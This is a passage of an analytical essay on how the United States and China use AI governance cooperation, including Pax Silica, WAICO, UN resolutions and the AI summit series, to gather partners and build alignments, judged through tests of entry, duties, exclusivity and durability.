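# How great powers use AI governance cooperation to build alliances

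## What it means to use AI cooperation to build alliances

Governments try to manage artificial intelligence together through summits, declarations, supply agreements and organisations. They also use this cooperation to gather partners against a rival. The Reuters report *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 14 August 2026) described a draft US State Department letter warning 35 states that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese AI coalition. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the department meant to send it.

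The American coalition is Pax Silica, a non-binding group on AI supply chains. Seven countries launched it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, a Washington technology-policy institute. The Chinese coalition is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Pax Silica's stated aim is to secure chips, minerals and energy, while WAICO's is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims don't conflict, so a state could want both. The draft letter makes more sense if membership also signals which side a state is on.

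### Cooperation, harmony and discord

Studies of international relations often start from the definition of cooperation in Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984). Under this definition, governments cooperate when they adjust their policies to what others want or can be expected to want, so that each comes to see the other's policy as helping it achieve its own aims. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which governments pursue their own interests without considering anyone else and the results happen to suit everybody, as in the idealised market of the classical economists. Harmony needs no diplomacy. When policies clash and nobody tries to adjust them, the result is discord, in which each government sees the others' policies as an obstacle and holds those governments responsible for it.

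Countries cooperate when they change their policies to accommodate one another. For example, one country might stop selling chip-making machines to a third because another asked it to, and lose the sales. If two countries each fund AI research for their own reasons and benefit from each other's published results, they are in harmony but not cooperating. The difference is easy to miss in AI diplomacy because a joint statement looks much the same whether the signatories have changed their policies or only written down what they were already doing.

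Cooperation in this sense is a reaction to conflict and usually occurs alongside it. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

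The definition also does not require goodwill or equality between the partners. Keohane pointed to studies of international crises and experiments with games, in which combining threats and punishments with promises and rewards often produced cooperation more effectively than persuasion and good example alone. A dominant state can organise cooperation among weaker ones. A threat to expel members, like the one in the State Department's draft, therefore does not by itself show that the cooperation is a sham, and to judge that, one has to know what the members would be cooperating on.

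### Alliance, alignment and coalition

Scholars have never agreed on what an alliance is. *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)* (Korolev, 2024) counts more than 30 definitions in the literature. Stephen Walt includes any formal or informal security cooperation between sovereign states. Glenn Snyder limits the term to a formal association of states for using, or not using, military force in specified circumstances against states outside the association. Korolev gives the example of the relationship between China and Russia, which different writers have called an entente, an axis of convenience, a romance and an "ambivalent embrace", with no agreed measure for judging which labels are wrong.

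For AI cooperation, it is enough to distinguish alliances, alignments and coalitions. An alliance is a formal promise of support. An alignment is a habit of taking the same side, with or without a treaty. A coalition is a group that states form for one purpose, though military writers often use the term more narrowly, for states fighting a war together. *'Alignment', not 'alliance'* (Wilkins, 2011) argues that people say "alliance" by reflex where "alignment" would be more accurate, and this is true of AI cooperation. Pax Silica is a coalition, and WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters and a founding agreement. Neither is an alliance in Snyder's sense.

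The founders of such bodies can hope to gain alignment, meaning that member governments routinely buy from the same suppliers, back the same rules and refuse the same rival. Some members are allies already. Japan, South Korea and Australia have defence treaties with the United States, so Pax Silica adds to an old relationship. Kazakhstan, which joined in June 2026, has no such treaty, so its alignment with Washington depends more on the coalition. Korolev would object to using "alignment" this broadly, since he treats military cooperation as its cornerstone. But he also prefers the term to "alliance" because it doesn't require a formal treaty, and most of the partnerships that governments have formed around AI don't have one.

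### Instrumental cooperation

Cooperation is instrumental when a state joins it mainly for a purpose other than solving the stated problem. That purpose may be to gain allies, please voters, win contracts or keep a rival's proposal off the agenda.

The definition includes the word "mainly" because motives are nearly always mixed. A government that worries about depending on Chinese minerals has a real problem and needs partners to solve it, but those partners will also be partners against China. No one can say where the wish to reduce that dependence ends and the wish to build a coalition against China begins, and the officials involved may disagree about it. The states that join also have their own purposes, including autonomy, which a coalition leader is unlikely to want to promote. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, described the country's goal as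 "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" in an interview for Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

Cooperation meant to build an alliance can still do some good. Two governments might sign a safety accord purely to flatter each other and end up with safer models. Sometimes states that set out to solve a technical problem get used to working together and gradually align politically without planning to.

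Official statements are poor evidence of motive. When Pax Silica began, the United States said it was "not about isolating others", as the Indian news site LatestLY reported. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, and agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily dismissed the signatories as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). Xi presented WAICO, which China founded, as an answer to the call of the Global South and a way to unite the international community, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation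 organization* (2026). Each side would say these things whether or not they were true. Leaked documents are better evidence, but they are rare, and a draft shows only what some officials wanted when they wrote it.

### Four tests

Motives are hard to see, so it is more useful to look at how governments build an arrangement and what they do once inside it. If the stated problem really motivates them, the arrangement should have the features that problem requires. This suggests four tests: entry, duties, exclusivity and durability.

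Entry concerns whether the founders admit the states whose help the stated problem requires. Which states those are depends heavily on the problem. An agreement on the dangers of the most advanced models would miss much of the industry if it left out either the United States or China, because the companies that build the models, chips and cloud infrastructure are overwhelmingly in those two countries, as the London institute Chatham House observes. An agreement to depend less on Chinese minerals can leave China out and still serve its purpose. Leaving out friendly suppliers is harder to explain, and Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports criticism that the group has left out Canada and Mexico. But a state's absence is weak evidence until the reason for it is known. The state may have declined to join, or the founders may have started small because a few governments can agree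 faster than many.

Membership in an AI partnership imposes duties if it changes what a state does with AI. The 35 states to which the draft letter was addressed had signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The statement lists what the signatories "aim", "plan", "seek", "endeavor" and "aspire" to do. Its firmest commitment on exports is that they will "explore opportunities" to sell AI systems abroad together. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Pax Silica itself is a signal to the rest of the world and brings no new semiconductor policy.

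Legal form does not determine whether an agreement involves cooperation, however. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, yet Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow it. A binding treaty might require only what its members already did before they signed, which Keohane would call harmony rather than cooperation. Cooperation can be assessed by comparing members' conduct before and after joining, including their export licences, their safety testing, and what their governments buy and from whom.

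A body is exclusive when its leaders punish a state for joining a rival body, even where the duties of the two do not conflict. Some exclusivity is reasonable, since no state can promise one group to keep advanced chips away from China and promise another to share them with China. But where the promises are as soft as those in the joint statement, there is little for a second membership to violate. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, suggests that the draft letter was meant to close the gap left by Pax Silica's non-binding nature. An American official offered Martina a different defence, that a country can hardly be considered a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to China's competing vision. This argument has some force for governments that share sensitive technology or plan investments together, but much less for a state that has only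 endorsed a statement of common purpose.

Durability is the hardest of the four to judge. An arrangement is durable if it survives a change in the political interests of the leaders who made it. Keohane argued that international regimes, the shared rules and expectations that govern an issue, are easier to maintain than to create and can outlast the conditions that produced them. If an arrangement falls apart as soon as one leader loses interest, its members probably were not getting much from it on its stated problem. Ian Bremmer, a political-risk analyst, raised this worry about Pax Silica in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world's AI alliances?* (2026), asking whether governments want to bet on Trump's policies when those "might not have staying power".

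As of December 2026, this test can produce few firm results, because Pax Silica is only a year old and WAICO is less than five months old. Lasting a long time would not prove much by itself, since military alliances can also last for decades.

Failing a single test is weak evidence of alliance-building. There are stronger grounds for suspicion when a body excludes states needed to solve the problem, imposes no AI-related duties on its members, and still penalises them for taking part in another forum. A body with heavy duties and strict exclusivity may be a serious attempt to solve a problem that involves an adversary, as is the case with export controls. The tests can show what an arrangement is suited to do, but not what a leader privately intended.

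### Why AI lends itself to this

A government can share chips and AI models with its friends and deny them to its rivals, which it cannot do with a stable climate, and few places make them. China and the United States together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Chatham House puts reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion in 2025 and expected Chinese investment that year at $98 billion. Even the United States relies on others for hardware. *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, published by Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, lists Taiwan for chip manufacturing, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, the Netherlands for lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and Japan for specialty chemicals. Washington therefore has something to offer partners and something to ask of them, which puts it in a good position to start a coalition.

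Most other states want access to AI technology. According to Chatham House, many governments in the Global South put securing infrastructure, training data and computing power ahead of writing their own rules, and middle powers have lost some of their appetite for strict governance because they fear being left behind. These states have reason to consider a supplier's political conditions, but they also have some bargaining power. Sharaf told Axios that the United States needs its technology in use around the world to keep its global position.

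AI also has military value. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI is integral to autonomous weapons and that states expect it to become a source of power. Martina reported that US officials pressed partners to choose sides, hoping to deny China resources in a race that might bring the winner military or economic dominance. A state that sells minerals or rents out computing power is therefore taking part in a security contest, whether or not it sees itself as doing so.

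### Main dates, 2023–2026

- **November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU sign a declaration on AI risks.
- **March and July 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts an American-sponsored resolution on safe AI, then a Chinese-sponsored one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.
- **February 2025:** The United States and Britain decline to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
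- **December 2025:** Seven countries sign the Pax Silica Declaration.
- **February 2026:** The US delegation at the India summit rejects global governance of AI and promotes "sovereign AI" for allies, as set out in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).
- **June 2026:** Thirty-five economies sign the AI Opportunity statement, and Kazakhstan joins Pax Silica.
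- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries, Kazakhstan among them, sign the agreement that founds WAICO.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to set up a channel on AI safety.
- **Mid-November 2026:** The United States and nine partners sign the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

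## How states use the institutions that already exist

Before Pax Silica and WAICO, most AI diplomacy took place in bodies that governments had founded for other purposes or at summits they called to discuss AI, and much of it still does. In September 2026, 128 delegations raised AI in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). A government that wants partners can find nearly all of them at these meetings without paying for a new headquarters.

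### An issue with no central institution

AI has no central institution like the World Trade Organization in trade. Tallberg and colleagues describe AI governance as a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions on one issue with no ranking among them. Citing a Council of Europe inventory, they report that international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. By 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI had listed more than 40 types of governance instrument, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Natorski finds in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only a handful of states take part actively and continuously in the most significant forums.

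No institution that deals with AI governance ranks above the others, so none can overrule another. A government that expects to lose in one can take the issue to another that is more likely to give it the result it wants, a practice called forum shopping. The choice matters because the institutions differ in their rules and membership. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote, and a majority can adopt a text over the objections of the strongest members. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The G7 consists of seven rich democracies.

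In *Institutional Balancing and International Relations Theory* (2008), Kai He named a related practice institutional balancing. States that trade heavily with a rival have much to lose by confronting it militarily, so they use institutions to limit it. Inclusive balancing brings the rival in and binds it with the institution's rules, while exclusive balancing keeps it out so that the members can organise without it. Kai He developed the idea by studying Southeast Asia, where the ASEAN Regional Forum drew China into regular security talks and ASEAN Plus Three brought China, Japan and South Korea together without the United States. Britain's invitation to China to attend the first AI safety summit in 2023 could be called inclusive balancing, though Britain also had the simpler reason that China builds advanced AI. A third option, known as competitive regime creation, is to found a new body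 to contest the rules of the old ones.

### Setting the agenda: the two resolutions of 2024

The United States introduced the first General Assembly resolution devoted to AI. American diplomats negotiated the draft for several months, kept military uses out of it, and built it around "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and human rights. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. China then introduced its own resolution, on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. The Assembly adopted that one on 1 July, also without a vote, with more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States.

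Neither resolution is binding, and the two don't contradict each other, so each power could co-sponsor the other's. The powers competed over how to define the problem. If the main problem is unsafe AI, the natural leaders are countries with advanced laboratories and experts in testing models, but if it is unequal access, the natural leader is whoever will supply models, training and equipment on easy terms.

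China and Zambia set up a Group of Friends on AI capacity-building at the UN, which gave China a standing caucus of sympathetic governments. In February 2026 China's representative urged the new scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance that July, neither the Group of Friends nor the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, mentioned human rights in its statement, according to a reading of the texts in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The EU, Australia and Uruguay all asked for AI grounded in human rights law.

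Governments ranked capacity-building first in the UN's consultations before the dialogue, while nearly every other group consulted ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). China chose a subject that most governments already cared about, so their support for it is evidence of what they want but only weak evidence that a bloc is forming behind Beijing. Japan, an American ally, also left human rights out of its statement.

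### Watering down a text: from Bletchley to New Delhi

A host that wants every important participant to sign an agreement has to write one that the most reluctant can accept. Negotiators reached the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact by consensus, and Chatham House reports the criticism that this reduced the text to the lowest common denominator. The AI summits that began in Britain face the same pressure.

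The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. It praised AI's opportunities but also warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models (quoted in Natorski).

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the hosts added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. In a longer ministerial statement, 27 countries, including the United States, and the EU undertook to work out when a model's risks become severe. China sent a delegation but did not sign the statement, although it had signed at an earlier summit. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments. No other summit in the series was as specific about dangerous models.

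France held the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. Its statement covered access to AI, the future of work and the energy that data centres use, and dropped the Bletchley warning of catastrophe. About 60 countries and organisations signed, with China back among them, but the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked excessive regulation in his speech. A year later Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that Vance had meant to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The British government gave a nearly opposite reason for refusing, which was that the text was unclear about global governance in practice and did not address national security enough. The two allies wanted different changes to the statement,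 although their refusals looked like a common front from outside.

India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. On the last day, Kratsios told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. The United States nevertheless endorsed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The declaration was about spreading AI's benefits and offered only voluntary initiatives, so the United States could sign it and still oppose global governance.

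Over four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the warning about dangerous models disappeared. American pressure only partly explains why the warning was dropped. It was already gone from the French text before Vance spoke, and Washington rejected the text anyway. India also had its own good reasons to prefer development to safety, because it was hosting a summit meant to represent poorer countries.

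### Voting against: the scientific panel

A state that votes against a popular text rarely stops it, but the vote puts its objection on record and forces other governments to show where they stand. This can help a state looking for allies, though it can also embarrass a state by revealing that it has few.

In August 2025, the General Assembly used resolution 79/325 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the evidence each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments and others. The resolution was a compromise that confined both bodies to non-military AI and allowed the Panel's reports to inform policy but not prescribe it. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on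 Security Council Equitable Representation*.

No country asked for a vote on the AI text. At the same sitting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The United States was evidently willing to stand alone that day, but it chose not to do so over AI.

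When the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, the United States alone pushed back and stayed away from the launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. When the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for the Panel on 12 February 2026, the American delegate requested a recorded vote. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

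The vote was 117 in favour and two against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel and objected only to the Russian nominee, who its delegate said managed a leading state-owned bank. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China. Israel, South Korea, Australia and Canada joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel. Some of the about 70 members that cast no vote may have preferred not to choose in public, but US opposition failed badly as an attempt to gather a coalition.

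Nine months later, in late November 2026, Russia put a draft on AI governance to the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI and called for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. It passed by a very different margin, 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant gives 42 abstentions. The plenary was due to consider it in December.

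This time Japan, Switzerland and Norway were on the American side. Yet the draft supported the Panel and Dialogue that most of these countries had welcomed, and it contained the human rights language that the EU had wanted in Geneva. They objected mainly to how Russia had handled the draft. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns largely procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to steer a separate UN digital process before talks on it had started. A Russian diplomat said that the draft's supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by certain countries and corporations. Many governments seem to have been voting on the sponsor as much as on the text. But Mexico voted yes while asking Russia to respect the existing mandates. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained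 because no one had secured money for poorer countries to attend the next Dialogue.

### Moving to a friendlier forum: the democratic clubs

American governments of both parties have preferred smaller groups for AI, though not always the same ones. An early example is the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed in 2018 as an international panel of experts. The first Trump administration held back, fearing that it would lead to heavy regulation, and by early 2020 the United States was the only G7 country outside the partnership. The administration decided to join in May 2020. Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way for democracies to shape AI together and to resist China's use of it. The partnership began work that June with 15 founding members, including India, and based its membership on the AI principles that the OECD,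 an organisation of mostly rich market economies, had agreed in 2019. China was not a member. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work.

This was what Kai He calls exclusive balancing, and it required little of the members. The United States' stated aim changed from avoiding regulation to countering China, but the partnership's tasks, research and advice, stayed about the same.

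Under Japan's chairmanship in 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. The OECD later set up a system for companies to report how they follow the code. The G7's leaders have since lost interest. Their texts from the Évian summit in June 2026 left the process out, Brookings notes, though specialists meeting in July were still discussing an updated version of the reporting system.

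By 2026 the United States had again narrowed its choice of partners. In June a State Department official said the country opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", and the administration preferred working with like-minded nations to working through bodies where Russia and China could shape the rules (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)).

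China makes the opposite choice for a similar reason. It has more sympathisers among the UN's 193 members than in the G7, and according to CSIS it has argued against letting AI governance become a "club of wealthy nations". The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* describes China as using UN-led bodies to bend global rules towards state control while presenting itself as a voice for the Global South. China also works through BRICS, a smaller group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. In July 2025 BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI that put the UN at the centre of global governance and stressed access for developing countries and each state's right to make its own rules. India's version of forum shopping is to take part in rival forums. It belongs to BRICS, was a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, and has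 since hosted a summit at which both the United States and China signed.

### Military AI: several forums at once

States discuss lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that existed before AI became a diplomatic subject. The talks have moved slowly, and a single objecting state can hold up the others. Tallberg and colleagues noted that the parties had agreed only on a preliminary working definition of the weapons.

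The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), first held in The Hague in 2023 and later in Seoul and A Coruña. Natorski quotes the statement in the Hague call to action that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations". The summits cover all military uses of AI, including planning and intelligence, and their organizers ask states for political endorsement rather than ratification.

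The United States meanwhile sought signatures for its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. *U.S. Leads Global Efforts in AI Governance and Trust* explains that the United States would keep supporting the Geneva talks but sought the declaration because the talks dealt with only one possible military use of AI. The point about scope is fair, but a declaration that one government drafts and others endorse also lets that government choose the wording and see which states support it, without risking a binding ban.

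States that want a ban or strict limits on autonomous weapons have gone to the General Assembly, where an objector has one vote and no veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports how much support they found there. But such a resolution cannot bind the countries that build the weapons, so the military powers keep their freedom of action. Weaker states are forum shopping here, apparently for the reason they give, which is to restrict these weapons.

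### Withdrawing: UNESCO

A state that leaves an institution saves money and signals contempt for it, but the remaining members go on developing rules without that state. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's body for education, science and culture, more than once, including at the end of 2018. In November 2021 UNESCO's members, China among them, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, the first text of its kind with nearly worldwide backing. The United States had no part in the decision. The Biden administration then argued for going back. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told Congress that UNESCO was working on norms for AI and that the United States should be present, and it rejoined in July 2023. Two years later the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again at the end of December 2026.

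The United States rejoined UNESCO partly because of AI, but AI apparently wasn't a reason for its later withdrawal. The administration complained about UNESCO's social causes and its admission of Palestine as a member. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of an AI strategy, though it has consequences for one. Chatham House argues that American departures, including the one from the World Health Organization, have weakened existing institutions while China continues to build up parallel ones.

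The United States has been more hesitant about leaving the UN's AI bodies. It voted against the Panel but, according to Brookings, still sent working-level officials to the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. This let the United States follow what others were agreeing without lending the meeting prestige.

China was more visible. Song Haitao, who directs an AI research institute in Shanghai, sits on the Panel in a personal capacity. 王 and 陈 (2026), in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, reported for Xinhua that he told the meeting developing countries lacked the means to test AI systems and set standards, and that China was systematically building this capacity through the UN. An independent expert can hold that view, but it is more valuable to Beijing when the United States is absent.

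### Who signed, and what it committed them to

| Text | Support | Who refused or stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China | – |
| US-sponsored General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | No vote; more than 120 co-sponsors | – |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| China-sponsored General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | No vote; more than 140 co-sponsors | – |
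| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, with China | United States, Britain |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No vote | – |
| Appointment of the Scientific Panel, February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | United States and Paraguay against |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, with the United States and China | – |
| Russian draft in the Second Committee, November 2026 | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions | United States, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and others against |

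The UN and the AI summits have the advantage of including both the United States and China, whose companies build the most advanced models, as well as the other countries those models affect. The G7 and the OECD do not include China, which matters a great deal for an agreement on dangerous models but much less for a reporting system that Western companies use.

None of the texts in the table obliges a government to change an export licence, test a model or pay for anything abroad. The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code come closest to imposing duties, but they apply to companies and are voluntary. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. The United States signed it under Biden, but the convention binds only states that ratify it.

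These forums are open and impose only light duties on their members, which makes them unsuitable as alliances. A state can attend the G7 and keep its seat at the UN, so a great power can infer little about a state's loyalty from its membership. A great power can still use the forums to reach an audience and to learn from who co-sponsors and who abstains. The "Dialogue of Dialogues" proposal that came out of Geneva would work within this limit. The UN would connect existing initiatives and help countries use common terms, risk categories and incident reports. Chatham House expects this to be useful mainly to countries outside the great-power contest, and says it cannot bind the United States or China, or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO.

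### Shared science and habits of contact

This may be asking too much of loose forums, which were never going to bring about disarmament. Their value may lie in what officials and scientists learn from each other there. The Bletchley summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the UN Panel has now produced a preliminary report of its own. Participants at a Brookings meeting in July 2026 saw views of AI risk converging across forums, partly because the two reports cover many of the same issues, such as biosecurity, cyberattacks and disruption to work.

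The best evidence for the objection comes from China. Participants at the same meeting noted that the international safety reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law and guide further work on tracking those risks. The forums therefore pass the duties test here indirectly, because a state changed what it does even though no text required it to. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) likewise argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about catastrophic dangers while competing over chips and supply chains.

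It is uncertain how much of this the forums caused. Governments may be growing more worried because the models are becoming more capable, in which case their concern would have grown without a summit. Participants at the Brookings meeting disagreed about whether recent American actions and model releases had already begun to change minds in Beijing, or whether only evidence of human-level AI would. They also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving openly released models.

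The forums may not last long enough to settle it. The Panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue is planned as an annual event but has authority to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

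## The new rival bodies: Pax Silica and WAICO

At the UN or a summit, even a great power has to share control of the agenda with the other participants, who can outvote it, as they outvoted the United States on the Scientific Panel. A government that founds its own body avoids much of this because it can draft the body's purpose and decide whom to invite.

### Competitive regime creation

The idea of competitive regime creation comes from *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), by the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), summarises it as dissatisfied states founding a new institution, so there must be an older one whose terms they dislike. A new body on a subject that nobody governs yet would not count, even if a rival resented it.

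A new institution does not necessarily force countries to choose between rival powers. Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*, compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a lender that China founded. Israel, a close partner of the United States, joined the bank in 2015. Competition between institutions can also have benefits. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), cited by Guey and colleagues, concluded that dividing AI governance among many forums has real drawbacks but lets the forums experiment and adapt.

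WAICO fits the concept of a body founded to contest existing rules fairly well, since China had already complained that rich countries were turning AI governance into a club. Pax Silica fits less well because there was no obvious earlier body on AI supply chains whose rules its founders wanted to replace. It looks more like exclusive balancing, in which states organise without their rival. The AI Opportunity Statement, which the United States promoted alongside Pax Silica, comes closer to contesting existing rules because its signatories endorse light regulation. According to StartMag, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, believes the "digital sovereignty" promoted in forums such as the UN's Global Digital Compact risks "synchronized mediocrity".

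### Pax Silica

According to ITIF, Pax Silica's seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. On 11 December 2025, the eve of the Pax Silica summit, the American and Japanese governments signed a joint statement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it with the Pax Silica Declaration in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The two governments called economic cooperation an indispensable part of their alliance. They also looked forward to efforts to "jointly engage partners across the Indo-Pacific and beyond", so at least two of the founders were thinking about recruitment before the coalition existed.

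The Declaration covers the whole supply chain, from mineral refining and energy generation to chips, data centres and the most advanced AI models. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They do not name China, though Western governments often raise these concerns about Chinese industry.

The Pax Silica Declaration has no rule for admitting members. An academic at the National University of Singapore told Fortune (2025) that the most likely candidates were countries that had relevant industries and were willing to align on economic security. The academic also thought that a small founding group could coordinate more easily on sensitive issues. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the early discussions without signing, but both had joined by June 2026.

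Countries evidently need approval to join Pax Silica. Bahrain's ambassador signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, before the country had been formally admitted, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Taiwan is not a signatory, although the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that the United States could not secure the AI supply chain without it. Taiwan instead endorsed the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration in a separate joint statement with the United States in January 2026, probably for diplomatic reasons, since most governments do not recognise it as a state.

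**Duties.** In the Declaration, the signatories "encourage", "seek", "support" and "believe". The closest they come to an obligation is recognising the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. Each government would still enforce its own policies, and the text does not require any of them to adopt a new one.

**Benefits.** The signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. This wording lets each supplier decide whom to trust. Members also get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Stanciuc.

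**Staff and money.** The Pax Silica Declaration creates no secretariat and sets no budget, and the US State Department convenes the meetings. In March 2026 the department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. A Senate committee has called for a State Department strategy that addresses Pax Silica, but it did so in explanatory material, not in an enacted law.

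Pax Silica had 24 signatories by late June 2026. StartMag reported that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama joined in the week of the June summit. Sources differ on how many joined that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gives nine, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) gives ten, based on the department's list. The EU also signed, and the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presented this as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", which was probably not an aim American officials had in mind.

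### The wider circle and the inner one

By the end of 2026, Pax Silica had about two dozen members, with a looser group around them and a smaller one among them.

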